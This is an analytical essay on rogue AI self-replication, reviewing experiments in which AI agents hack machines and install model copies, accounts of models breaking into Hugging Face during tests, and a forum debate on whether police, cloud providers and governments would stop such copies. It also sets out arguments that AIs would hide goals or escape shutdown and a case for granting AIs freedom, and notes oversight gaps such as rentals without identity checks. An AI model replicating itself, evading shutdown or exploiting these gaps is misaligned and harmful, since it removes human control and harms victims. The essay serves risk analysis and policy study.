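# Would society respond to rogue AI replication, and does the scale of the operation decide it?

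## What rogue AI replication is and who could act against it

Rogue AI replication is the scenario in which an AI system copies itself onto computers and keeps running there without any person or organisation directing or authorising it. Researchers call this ability autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which means obtaining computing capacity, setting up a copy that runs on it and adjusting to obstacles, all without human help. An AI can have this ability without rogue replication taking place. A criminal could release a self-copying AI on purpose, in which case the police would have a person to look for, or an AI could have the ability for years and never use it.

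Most of the research is about whether AI systems can carry out rogue replication. A smaller argument, from a 2024 forum dispute, is about what everyone else would do if somebody noticed the copies. That depends a good deal on what the copies run on and who controls it.

### What there is to copy, and where it can run

A language model is a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights, set how strongly the artificial neurons in the model's network connect, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* explains. Anyone with the file and a suitable machine can run the model. A working AI agent also needs its written instructions and the software that lets it use tools, but the weights take up most of the space. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights of one fairly large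 model, Qwen3.5-122B, at about 119 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick.

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers send in requests over the internet. Such a model would have to get its weights off those servers before it could run copies of itself elsewhere. An open-weight model doesn't face this obstacle because anyone can download its weights, and once enough people have done so, nobody can recall them.

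The other ingredient is compute, or computing capacity, which here means chiefly the specialised chips (GPUs) that run AI models. Many people who use these chips rent them by the hour through an account with a cloud provider, a company that rents out machines in its data centres. Air and colleagues put the rate at $1 to $2 an hour for a single A100, an older data-centre chip that can run a 27-billion-parameter model (parameters are roughly the weights), and $5 to $8 an hour for the pair of newer H100s that Qwen3.5-122B needs. Running one copy on one A100 would cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year, a small sum for a cloud provider. A thousand copies would cost $9 million to $18 million.

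An AI with no operator could pay for compute like any other customer. It would need money, whether earned honestly or not, and a provider willing to open an account for it. It would also leave a customer record and a trail of payments, and the provider could cut off its access.

A rogue AI could instead take over other people's devices, which would require no rent but would be a crime from the first device onward. A network of hijacked devices under common control is a botnet. Criminals have run botnets since the early days of the internet, typically on badly secured gadgets such as TV boxes and security cameras, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*. The devices have thousands of owners rather than one landlord, and each owner may notice only that a television is slightly slow.

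Anthropic's researchers don't claim to know what form rogue AI replication would take. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them imagining a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a skilled hacking model that rapidly breaks into data centres, or a model that "scams people for compute credits".

### How close the capability is in late 2026

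Black, Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of tests that splits the ability to self-replicate into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, copying onto new compute, and staying there for long periods. They found that the models of 2025 posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they passed many of the component tests and were improving fast. AISI reported that models did consistently well at obtaining compute, including finding their way around cloud providers' websites, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access.

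Copying is the part that has since improved. In May 2026 Air and colleagues, most of them at Palisade Research, published an experiment that combined breaking into a machine and copying a model onto it in one task. Each run used two machines on a closed network, one running an AI agent and the other hosting a website with a deliberate security flaw. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second machine and set up a working model there, and the run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request. Nobody helped the agent during the run. The team did this more than 1,000 times with various models and set-ups.

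Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Opus 4.5, released that November, succeeded in 6 of 37 (16%), and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). OpenAI's models went from zero with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4 over a similar period. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

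The 81% figure, up from 6%, measures Claude's skill at breaking into a machine and setting up another developer's model, not at copying itself. Claude had no access to its own weights, so the researchers gave it Qwen3.5-122B to install. The open-weight models did copy themselves, but at lower rates. Qwen3.6-27B put a working copy of itself on the target in 16 of 48 runs, using one A100. In a separate demonstration, the same model copied itself along a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes from a single prompt, and then the researchers stopped it.

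But each target had one simple flaw and none of the defences a company would normally run, and the agents knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think that finding real servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right chips is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. The agents had also been told to replicate. AISI, whose results Air and colleagues cite, had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that criminals using such agents were the more realistic worry, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to spread by copying itself.

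In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether a much smaller model could replicate itself on much worse hardware. They wrote it for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities. The post, dated 12 October, reports two main experiments, and much of the press coverage confused the two.

In one experiment, the researchers linked 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a single 26-billion-parameter model across them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the model generated 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or one word every three or four seconds.

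The other experiment tested whether an AI agent could spread through a network of eight simulated Android devices, with an entry point deliberately left open. The agent had to move from device to device and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test finished the sequence on its own. GLM-5.2 was far too big to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on them. As Tom's Hardware points out, the experiments did not show a small model copying itself across cheap hardware.

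Models of up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps of replication but make mistakes when they string them together. Zhou and Freeman project that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and that small self-copying models "may be possible soon after". They extrapolate from a general index of AI ability, not from replication tests, so I would treat the date as rough.

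The replies were mixed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make", and that he saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Global News that the likelihood is unknown, but is above zero and not a certainty.

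Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s and botnets more recently, expects self-replicating models to arrive. But in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he objects that Anthropic's test network was trivially easy to break into and that splitting one model across several devices is "not full propagation". He thinks a real AI botnet would more likely put a small program on each device and have it take instructions from elsewhere in the network. Some machines would then matter more than others, and anyone trying to stop the botnet might be able to target those. Zhou and Freeman warn of the opposite, a replicator with "no centralized point to shut off". Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, disagreed only about the timing and would have guessed the summer of 2027.

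The figures for TV boxes support Martin's view for now. Anthropic estimates that a botnet of two million such devices would supply about as much computing as 40 H100s. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, 40 H100s rent for $100 to $160 an hour, or around a million dollars a year, so an AI with that much money could rent them instead of infecting two million devices. The botnet's potential growth is harder to dismiss. Tom's Hardware estimates that infecting that many devices would take some 6,300 years of agent time, but every new copy can join in the work. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. At three days per doubling, one device becomes two million in about nine weeks, provided that nobody interferes and there are enough vulnerable devices.

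We can learn little from this about an AI that pays for computing power instead of breaking into machines, because neither experiment tested that route from end to end.

### Who could step in

AI developers can act before anyone else, by testing a model and withholding it from release. Air and colleagues note that this check has loosened, as Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the capability thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. Developers can also close the accounts of customers who misuse a hosted model. The agents discussed in *personality self replicators*, a LessWrong post, would spread their instructions from machine to machine while still sending requests to a leading company's model, so the company could cut them off if it could tell them from its other customers. A developer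 can't cut off an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. Developers also can't always contain their models during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts how several OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in July 2026.

Cloud providers have the most direct power over an AI that rents its machines. They hold the account details, know how many chips the customer is using and can switch the machines off. They can also run know-your-customer checks to establish who a customer is, before or during the service. But each provider controls only its own data centres. Palisade's four-machine chain ran on three providers, so three companies would have had to act.

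Payment firms, such as banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, can refuse a transaction or freeze an account. This could stop an AI from renting compute but would not affect one running on stolen devices.

The internet provider is the nearest equivalent of a landlord for hijacked home devices. It can't repair an infected device, but it can warn the customer and restrict the connection until the customer deals with the infection. Anthropic recommends limiting infected customers to a short list of safe websites, which Engadget describes as very effective against the 2016 botnet Mirai. A model spread over many devices would also generate heavy traffic, which should make it easier to spot.

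Police can seize servers, obtain court orders and work with companies on a takedown, a coordinated action to disable a botnet or criminal service. They usually aim to arrest someone, but in rogue replication there is nobody to arrest. The machines may also be in several countries, as Palisade's were, and Canadian police would need Finnish help to enforce a Canadian warrant on a server in Finland.

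Security agencies, such as the one Martin used to run, can investigate, warn the public and pass technical evidence to firms and police forces. Some governments can also disrupt computers abroad. But agencies often depend on a private company to shut the AI down.

Each of these organisations can do something about a rogue AI, and many of the steps are ones they already take against ordinary fraudsters and hackers. The remaining questions are whether any of them would act if they saw the signs of one, and whether size decides it, so that an operation ignored at $10,000 a year would bring a response at $10 million.

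## The argument over whether anyone would try to stop it

The dispute began on 31 May 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that people who worry about AI were paying too little attention to rogue replication.

Segerie, who wrote the post while at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, argued that if a GPU costs $1 an hour to rent, an AI that reliably earns $1 an hour can keep itself running, and one that earns more can pay for copies. He expected the number of copies to level off, but by then the AI might resemble an endemic virus, since anyone could download the model again and a single surviving copy could restart the spread. He thought early versions would probably be dumb enough for people to stop if they caused too much disruption.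 He left open how strongly society would respond and whether it would cope any better than it had with Covid.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that he thought the opposite. Rogue AIs would operate on the fringes of society, constantly fending off people trying to find them and shut them down. They would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models, with far less compute. Once they were spending large sums, they would have to fool the police and anyone else who might take an interest.

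Segerie objected that it wasn't clear people would try to react at all. Ngo answered that this depends a lot on scale. If the AIs were using millions of dollars of compute and were "effectively large-scale criminal organizations", he said, people would have many ways to detect and suppress them. Both wrote only a few sentences on the point, and neither offered evidence. Other commenters supplied much of the argument.

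### Three disagreements in one

The thread conflates three claims: that nobody would try to stop a rogue AI, that an attempt would fail, and that failure would matter. Someone can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others.

Hjalmar Wijk, for example, defended only the claim that an attempt to stop rogue AIs would fail, and only in part. He thought rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort. He agreed that the world could limit their size, and he would have been surprised to see them compete with companies that had many more GPUs.

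Ngo cared most about whether failing to stop a rogue AI would matter. Segerie had suggested that we might be stuck forever with a malicious AI that was "pretty annoying" and killed some people. Ngo called this "incredibly small compared with the benefits of AI". He could therefore concede that nobody would bother to chase a small rogue AI and still not worry.

Aaron Scher was the one who pressed Ngo on whether anyone would try. Scher found it plausible that humanity would be very cautious about AI autonomy, "including hunting and shutting down all autonomous AIs", and put the chance at about 60%. The arguments he was considering didn't, he thought, justify going above 70%. (Segerie also gave a figure of 60%, but for something else: the chance of a gradual, irreversible loss of control if an AI became fully able to adapt and hide.)

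Scher's 60% is one person's guess from 2024 about an extreme response, a worldwide hunt. A cloud provider closing a single fraudulent account is also a response, and a much more likely one. So the other 40% includes many scenarios in which someone still responds.

### The premises on each side

The case that people might leave a rogue AI alone comes mostly from Scher, with the last premise from Segerie:

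1. No known law in any country forbids an autonomous AI from existing, provided it obeys the law otherwise.
2. Dealing with rogue AIs properly would take either the cooperation of dozens of countries or hacking operations on foreign soil.
3. The public may not care whether autonomous AIs exist.
4. An AI that does no visible harm gives nobody a pressing reason to act.
5. Rules against rogue AIs would also burden useful AI, so governments may not adopt them until something goes badly wrong.

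Ngo's case for expecting a response goes roughly like this:

1. The more work a rogue AI does, the easier it is to detect and shut down.
2. A rogue AI that uses millions of dollars of compute is in effect a large criminal organisation.
3. Police, firms and others have many ways of finding and suppressing such an organisation, and it has to escape all of them.
4. A world that could pause AI development could also throttle rogue AIs.

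Both conclusions could be true. A small, quiet AI might survive for years while the police went after a large one. The disagreement would then be about how large an operation has to be before anyone responds, and how much harm an AI could do while staying smaller than that.

### Law, borders and the harmless AI

Scher's point about the law covers fewer cases than it first appears to. An AI can't own property or sign a contract in its own right, so one that rents computers has to do it in somebody's name. If the name is false, the AI is probably committing fraud, and if a real person lent it, the police have someone to question. An AI that takes over other people's machines is already breaking the law. A cloud provider can usually close an account under its own terms of service, without a criminal statute. The missing law matters most to the police, who could not act against an AI merely for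 running.

Borders are a bigger obstacle, but they mainly affect whether a response succeeds, not whether anyone attempts one. Scher mentioned the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent for reaching into another country to stop a dangerous technology. He doubted that autonomous AIs would seem threatening enough to warrant the same. But a partial response doesn't require intervening in another country. A provider in Finland can switch off its own machines without asking anyone in India, although the AI would keep its copies elsewhere.

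Wijk argued that large numbers of GPUs around the world are untracked, and that some countries would keep looser rules even if the United States and its allies tightened theirs. He added that hacker networks and insurgencies have been very hard to eliminate, even for well-funded opponents. This is good evidence that some rogue AIs would survive a crackdown, but it gives no reason to think that nobody would attempt one.

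The argument that no one would try to stop a rogue AI is strongest when the AI is harmless. Scher imagined autonomous AIs operating like small companies, while people on Twitter demanded empirical evidence of danger and pointed out that small companies don't cause catastrophes. He wasn't sure anyone would make a major effort to limit AIs that left people alone.

By the summer of 2026, some forum users thought they already saw this indifference. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) had shown that AI agents could drive a self-copying worm through a laboratory network. In the comments on *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a LessWrong post about the study, one person complained that most people felt comfortable dismissing that year's AI security breaches as marketing stunts or badly run tests, because nobody had suffered bodily harm or a massive financial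 loss.

Another commenter there gave an 80% chance that such worms would be loose by the end of 2027, and expected most people to "laugh at it and move on". They compared this to the reaction when ransomware hits public offices, which is mostly ridicule. But police also investigate ransomware and companies spend money to prevent it, so public amusement doesn't rule out an official response.

*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, another forum post, argues on economic grounds that a harmless rogue AI could never become large. Firms with existing business connections could start up a new AI worker for less than a lone AI pays to keep itself running, so the lone AI would find no customers. Turning to crime would help little, because cartels and intelligence agencies would run their own AIs with similar advantages.

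This argument assumes a labour market already full of AI workers, and an AI that pays its own costs. An AI running on stolen machines would pay no rent and could undercut everyone, but it wouldn't be harmless. If the argument is even roughly right, an honest rogue AI would tend to stay poor and therefore small, and one that grew large would probably have done so through crime. That would support Ngo's second premise, which treats a large rogue AI as a criminal organisation without explaining why it would be one.

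This doesn't fully answer Segerie's worry about what a small AI might become. He expected open-source developers to keep making models smaller and cheaper to run, and thought a rogue AI would benefit from their work. If firms and governments wait for visible harm, they may face a more capable AI by the time they act.

Segerie argued that most AI development is beneficial and that rules against rogue AIs would get in its way. He doubted that governments would do anything about open-weight models without a big "warning shot", meaning an incident alarming enough to change minds. His point about the burden on useful AI applies more to prevention than to response, because a ban on releasing such models would affect everybody who uses them, while closing a rogue AI's accounts once it has appeared does not affect other customers.

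Know-your-customer checks fall between the two. A commenter who shared Segerie's worries thought imposing them on all cloud providers would be quite feasible and would greatly slow a rogue AI's first steps. They would inconvenience legitimate customers, but much less than a ban on open-weight models would.

### What the public wants

Of Scher's premises, pollsters have come closest to testing the one about the public, which he based on how people behave. He wrote that few people would stop using Facebook if we got credible evidence that Mark Zuckerberg was a lizard or a robot, and that many people use the products of technology bosses they think are terrible.

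In the United States, at least, the public did care about losing control of AI in 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. In it, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. The survey also found that 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. Democrats and Republicans were only five points apart on each question. Voters under 35 were less supportive, but 74% still wanted the off switch.

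Other polls found similar concern. In a Fox News survey, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favorable after improving for two years, most sharply among young adults. The Annenberg Public Policy Center described concern about AI as bipartisan and said the public was waiting to see what politicians would do.

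The off-switch figure may overstate support, because people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible and this one mentioned no trade-off. The same survey shows how much wording matters. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57% of voters preferred to ban data centres from their area, but support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative included safety guardrails.

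The AI Policy Institute did make voters choose between policies on other questions, with similar results. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards, including guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control, to no regulation by 78% to 8%. That is some evidence against Segerie's fear that the benefits of AI would make rules unacceptable, though it's easier to support a rule in a survey than to live with it.

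None of these questions describes the kind of rogue AI Scher had in mind. Companies build off switches into their own systems. Voters might feel differently about an AI that has no operator and has hurt nobody, particularly if stopping it meant their internet provider restricted their connection until they cleaned up an infected television.

Scher has a better case on behaviour. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. The share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Yet Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of respondents in the same poll said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from the year before. The title of Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026)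 describes the same split.

People who use AI can still want a rogue one stopped, just as people who drive every day want the police to stop drunk drivers. Much of the response also wouldn't depend on public opinion. A cloud provider's fraud team, for example, closes an account because the card was stolen. Public pressure matters more for new laws and for expensive operations abroad, where a government has to justify the cost.

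### Would millions of dollars attract attention?

Ngo mainly argued that growth makes a rogue AI easier to catch. He thought stopping its crimes would be hard, but stopping it from paying for compute would be relatively easy.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on methods for controlling AIs that may not share human goals, disagreed about the compute. To cut off a capable AI, governments would have to control who buys or rents eight-H100 machines, and he thought this could be quite difficult. Another commenter then said they had rented three such machines the week before without any identity check. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, those 24 chips would cost about $10,000 to $16,000 for a week, or $500,000 to $850,000 for a year. This is one anecdote from 2024, but it suggests that a rogue AI could get some way towards Ngo's millions before a provider asked who it was.

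The same disagreement came up in the comments on *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*. One commenter thought a thief could take compute worth millions without drawing much attention, because the leading AI companies use so much more than that. Another replied that what matters is whether the compute is used to commit crimes, and that people would notice very fast if an AI used it for a hundred attacks on Fortune 500 companies, each like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

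The second commenter seems closer to the truth. Ngo's original sentence includes two conditions, millions of dollars of compute and large-scale crime, and the crime is what gives outsiders a reason to look. An AI that extorts $5 million from hospitals has victims who call the police. Spending alone may not draw attention, because a customer who spends $5 million a year on rented chips and pays on time looks like an ordinary AI start-up.

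A large criminal operation may look small to the people who see part of it. Wijk suggested that a rogue AI might operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security. An operation with $5 million a year and 200 cells would spend $25,000 a year on each, and a provider or a local police force might only ever find one. Ngo could answer that each additional cell gives somebody another chance to catch one and trace the rest. Which effect is stronger depends on how well firms and police forces share information. Nobody in the 2024 thread discussed this, and past cases of fraud and botnets are better evidence than intuition.

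### If the world could pause AI

Ngo's remaining premise is that a world able to pause AI development could easily throttle rogue AIs as well. Ngo was replying to Segerie, who had suggested that if companies paused because nobody had worked out how to make AI safe, rogue AIs might keep improving in the meantime.

Ngo compared worrying about rogue AIs to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme during an arms race between the United States and China. In his analogy, the two big powers each think it might be possible to invent a weapon far more destructive than a nuclear bomb, and each fears that the other will get there first. North Korea could cause trouble, but its programme would always be much smaller and would fall further behind as the others advanced. If there were enough political will to end the race, the two powers could easily solve the problem of North Korea too, for instance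 by China putting pressure on it.

Together with Ngo's earlier point about keeping up, this means a rogue AI can lose whether or not AI companies keep developing new models. Their models will surpass it if they continue, and governments that make them stop can also act against the rogue AI.

Greenblatt thought Ngo was probably right, at "maybe 60%", but didn't find that reassuring enough. He worried about a slowdown that works on companies but not on much else. An AI company is easier to track and shut down than a rogue AI because it needs human employees. Complete defence might also require measures so extreme that organisations would refuse to take them. He guessed that quite powerful AIs on the loose might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

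Greenblatt's objection is strong. To pause AI development, governments would have to deal with a fairly small number of companies, which have offices, staff and enormous data centres. Political will would help with that and with throttling rogue AIs, but throttling needs different tools because governments would have to deal with anyone who rents out a GPU, and perhaps with the owners of millions of badly secured devices.

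North Korea is also an awkward example for Ngo. It has a government, a territory and a powerful neighbour that can pressure it, none of which a rogue AI would have, and it still built nuclear weapons. The analogy fits at least as well with Wijk's view that the world might keep rogue AIs small without ever getting rid of them.

### Leaving it alone on purpose

Some people think leaving a rogue AI running could be a sensible policy, whereas both sides so far have assumed it would be a failure.

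*Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the practical case for giving AIs legal rights. AIs whose goals differ from ours will probably arrive before AIs that are strong enough to take over. Such an AI knows that its owners can modify it or shut it down at any time, so it has a reason to hide its goals or escape. If the law let it own property, sign contracts and bring legal claims, it might do better by trading openly. The discussion under the post includes the example of an AI of roughly human ability that only wants paperclips. With legal rights, it could buy or make them, whereas if it committed fraud, it would risk being deactivated and getting none.

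*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* adds a moral argument. Barnett would be "pretty happy" to bring AIs with different values into the legal system and give them some control of the future, just as he would with human children who didn't share his exact values. He considers the preference for human values over AI values largely arbitrary.

One critic compared the practical case to giving burglars our money so they don't have to sneak around. Whatever the law allows, some AIs will gain by breaking it and will look for ways to do so secretly. The paperclip AI gets more paperclips if it can own property, and it might get even more if it could also secretly start a pandemic, since AIs don't get sick.

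The reply was that people have conflicting values too, and mostly live together peacefully because their institutions make cooperation worthwhile. The critic answered that most people also badly want to fit in with those around them, and that we shouldn't expect powerful AIs to share this. That seems right, so the law would have to do more to keep AIs cooperating than it does for us. This is harder with an AI that can copy itself, because punishing one copy may do little to deter the others.

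The proposal would still change what counts as a failure to respond. An AI that stole compute or defrauded people would remain a target, but the proposal would protect Scher's small company, the AI that pays its way and harms nobody. A government could decide to let that AI run, perhaps on condition that it registered and paid tax. This would be a real choice only if officials knew about the AI and could stop it. It would also be hard to defend to voters, 86% of whom want a guaranteed off switch, and the forum post concedes that the idea would probably be very unpopular at first.

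## Why being noticed is not the same as being stopped

A cloud provider can notice something strange and do nothing, because nobody understands it, is in a position to fix it, or thinks fixing it is worth the effort. Ngo expected people to notice a large rogue AI and treated noticing as most of what it takes to stop one, but several later steps must also succeed, and each can fail on its own.

### From detection to suppression

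Detection happens when someone outside the operation sees signs of it, whether or not they understand them. Suppose a rogue AI rents forty GPUs and runs them day and night. An employee of the rental company who glances at the usage graph has detected the operation, even if nothing about the graph seems unusual to them.

Recognition means the observer understands that the activity is unauthorised, or that an AI without an operator is behind it. The employee may never realise either, because although the usage is odd for a new customer, the customer pays on time and AI start-ups use GPUs in unusual ways.

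The information then has to reach someone with the power to act, and that is often not the person who understood the problem. An internet provider may recognise that a customer's TV box has joined a botnet but have no duty to fix it, while the owner, who could unplug the box, doesn't know anything is wrong.

Someone who notices an AI agent misbehaving on the open internet may have nobody suitable to tell. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines what happens as agents from different organisations start to interact. A company that runs every agent in a system can shut any of them down, but no central authority governs agents on public infrastructure, and some of the risks fall to no existing organisation. The report is mostly about agents that some organisation has deployed, so an AI with no owner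 would be even harder to deal with.

Someone who is able to stop a rogue AI operation must also decide to do it. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* includes an interview with a large IT firm that houses clients' machines and supplies electricity, cooling and possibly a network connection. The firm's representative said of what clients run on those machines, "It could be unspeakably awful, but it's not our business." The interview was about data protection, and the firm would presumably obey a court order. Still, it could end an operation by unplugging the machines, but it has decided in advance not to check what its clients run.

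Suppression means that a response ends the operation or keeps it small. A provider might close one account within the hour while copies keep running elsewhere. Much larger efforts have also fallen short. Security firms organised against the Conficker worm within months of its appearance in 2008, but it was still on many machines years later.

### Multiplying the steps

A response requires all of the first four steps, so its probability is their product:

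P(response) = P(detection) × P(recognition, given detection) × P(someone with power knows, given recognition) × P(decision to act, given all of these)

In a purely illustrative case, a rogue AI has a 90% chance of being detected. If it is detected, there is a 30% chance that the observer recognises what they are seeing, then an 80% chance that the news reaches someone who can act, and then a 50% chance that this person decides to act. The chance that anyone responds is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 11%, even though people are very likely to notice the AI. If responses succeed 70% of the time, the chance of suppression is about 8%.

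In this example, making detection certain would raise the chance of a response only from 11% to 12%, while doubling the chance of recognition would raise it to 22%. Ngo could therefore be right that a large rogue AI is easy to spot but wrong to expect a response.

Each step's probability has to be estimated given that the earlier steps succeeded, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. An AI that has just disabled a hospital's computers is easier to recognise as a problem, and whoever recognises it will be much keener to act. For that AI the numbers might be 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.71. Estimates based on a typical quiet case would badly understate the response to a destructive one.

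The formula also describes a single chance to respond, and a big operation creates many. Wijk's rogue AI is split into separate cells. If it had 200 cells, each with an independent 11% chance of drawing a response, somebody would almost certainly respond to at least one. That chance would be lower if the cells weren't independent, and they may not be, since providers may all misread the same pattern for the same reason. On average, though, only about 22 cells would close and 178 would carry on, and a profitable AI could replace the 22. Size can therefore make some response nearly certain without making suppression likely, unless someone works out that the cells belong together.

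### Stopping an AI without knowing it is one

A 30% chance of recognition may be reasonable if the observer has to work out that an AI is running with no operator. A fraud team can stop the machines without working this out, because closing an account over a stolen card shuts them down regardless of who or what was using them. This is a routine response, which firms and authorities make under their ordinary procedures for abuse, fraud or cybercrime. An AI-specific response is one they make because they know or believe the operation is a rogue AI.

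*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the routine route. The paper comes from Arcadia Impact, an AI governance organisation, and draws on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and digital investigation. It advises investigators to treat AI agents like human actors for security purposes. Agents increasingly use the same devices and interfaces as people, so looking for technical signatures unique to AI brings diminishing returns. Investigators do better to follow up anything that would deserve attention whether a person or a program was behind it.

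That is encouraging if the AI funds itself with stolen cards, because fraud teams already look for those. It helps much less with Scher's harmless AI company, which pays its bills and breaks no rule that a fraud team enforces.

The bigger weakness of a routine response is that it stops too early. A fraud team has done its job when the losses stop, and may then wipe the rented machines and move on to the next case. Someone who knew that the account belonged to a self-copying AI would want to find the remaining copies. They would preserve the machines for examination, trace the payments to other accounts, ask other providers to check their own customers, and keep searching after the first few accounts were closed.

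Suppose the illustrative numbers stay the same, except that recognising ordinary fraud is 70% likely instead of 30%. The chance of a response rises to about 25%, more than twice that of the AI-specific route. But if closing one account ends the whole operation only 10% of the time, the chance of suppression is about 2.5%, roughly a third of the 8% for the AI-specific route.

Closing an account for fraud can expose a rogue AI, for instance if the engineer checks what was running on it and finds a model with instructions to copy itself. But an engineer who wipes the machine first may destroy the best evidence anyone will get. If the AI has only one or two copies, a routine closure might stop it by luck.

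### How often the police act

Nobody has data on how often people decide to act against rogue AIs. Cybercrime statistics are the nearest substitute, at least for the police. In England and Wales a central bureau, run by the City of London Police, reviews reports of fraud and computer misuse (hacking, malware and similar offences) and passes selected cases to police forces. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* gives these totals for the year to March 2025:

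| | Fraud | Computer misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Offences recorded | 1,225,778 | 55,576 |
| Offences sent to a police force | 50,715 (4.1%) | 2,202 (4.0%) |
| Charges or court summonses | 5,530 (0.5%) | 61 (0.1%) |

The rows don't follow the same cases through the system, because some of the charges relate to offences from earlier years. Even so, about one charge for every 900 computer misuse offences is very low. The charge rate that year for crimes with a direct victim, such as theft and assault, was 6.3%. Newer figures aren't available because the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) omits fraud and computer misuse while the City of London Police move to a new reporting system.

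The Home Office says fraudsters often work anonymously and from abroad, and that police forces receive a fraud case only when there is a viable lead. Of the 4,667 computer misuse cases police closed that year, 3,190 ended without a suspect. A bureau that ranks cases by the chance of catching someone has little reason to rank a rogue AI's case near the top, unless it assumes that a human criminal is responsible.

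The bureau's priorities affect which offences it sends to forces. After it changed its criteria to favour the cases with the best prospects for enforcement, the number of fraud offences it sent doubled. The number of computer misuse offences it sent fell by 35%, even though recorded offences had risen by 36%.

If only the police could act, and they treated a rogue AI like the average computer misuse report, the 50% chance of a decision in the first example would drop to about 4%, and the chance of a response would be under 1%. That is surely too pessimistic for a large operation, because the average report concerns something small. The rise in fraud referrals, for example, included one very large case for the Metropolitan Police. The statistics also miss most routine responses, such as a bank blocking a payment or a provider closing an account, because these aren't recorded as charges. They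 are a reasonable guide to how rarely cybercriminals end up in court, but they undercount how often someone disrupts them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Justice System Failing Cybercrime Victims, Cyber Helpline Finds* reports a similar result. A charity that supports victims calculated that 98% of cyber-enabled crimes in England and Wales lead to no further action. The charity defines these crimes broadly, including stalking and intimate image abuse. It blames a shortage of money and training, and cites a government estimate that less than 1% of police resources go to cybercrime.

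TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* reports that the FBI received more than a million cybercrime complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.87 billion, or roughly $20,000 per complaint. A company that lost $20,000 to a rogue AI would be competing with a very large number of other victims for investigators' attention.

### Why victims and firms don't report

Police also can't act on crimes that nobody reports to them. The Office for National Statistics estimates from a survey that England and Wales had about 692,000 computer misuse incidents in the year to March 2025, more than twelve times the number of recorded offences. The comparison is rough because the survey asks only individuals, while the recorded offences also include crimes against organisations. Excluding those crimes would widen the gap.

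Businesses are more likely to report, but most still don't. The UK government found that 40% of British businesses that had identified a breach or attack in the previous year reported the most disruptive one outside the firm. Among those that didn't, 72% said it wasn't significant enough, 10% didn't know whom to tell and 5% thought reporting would make no difference.

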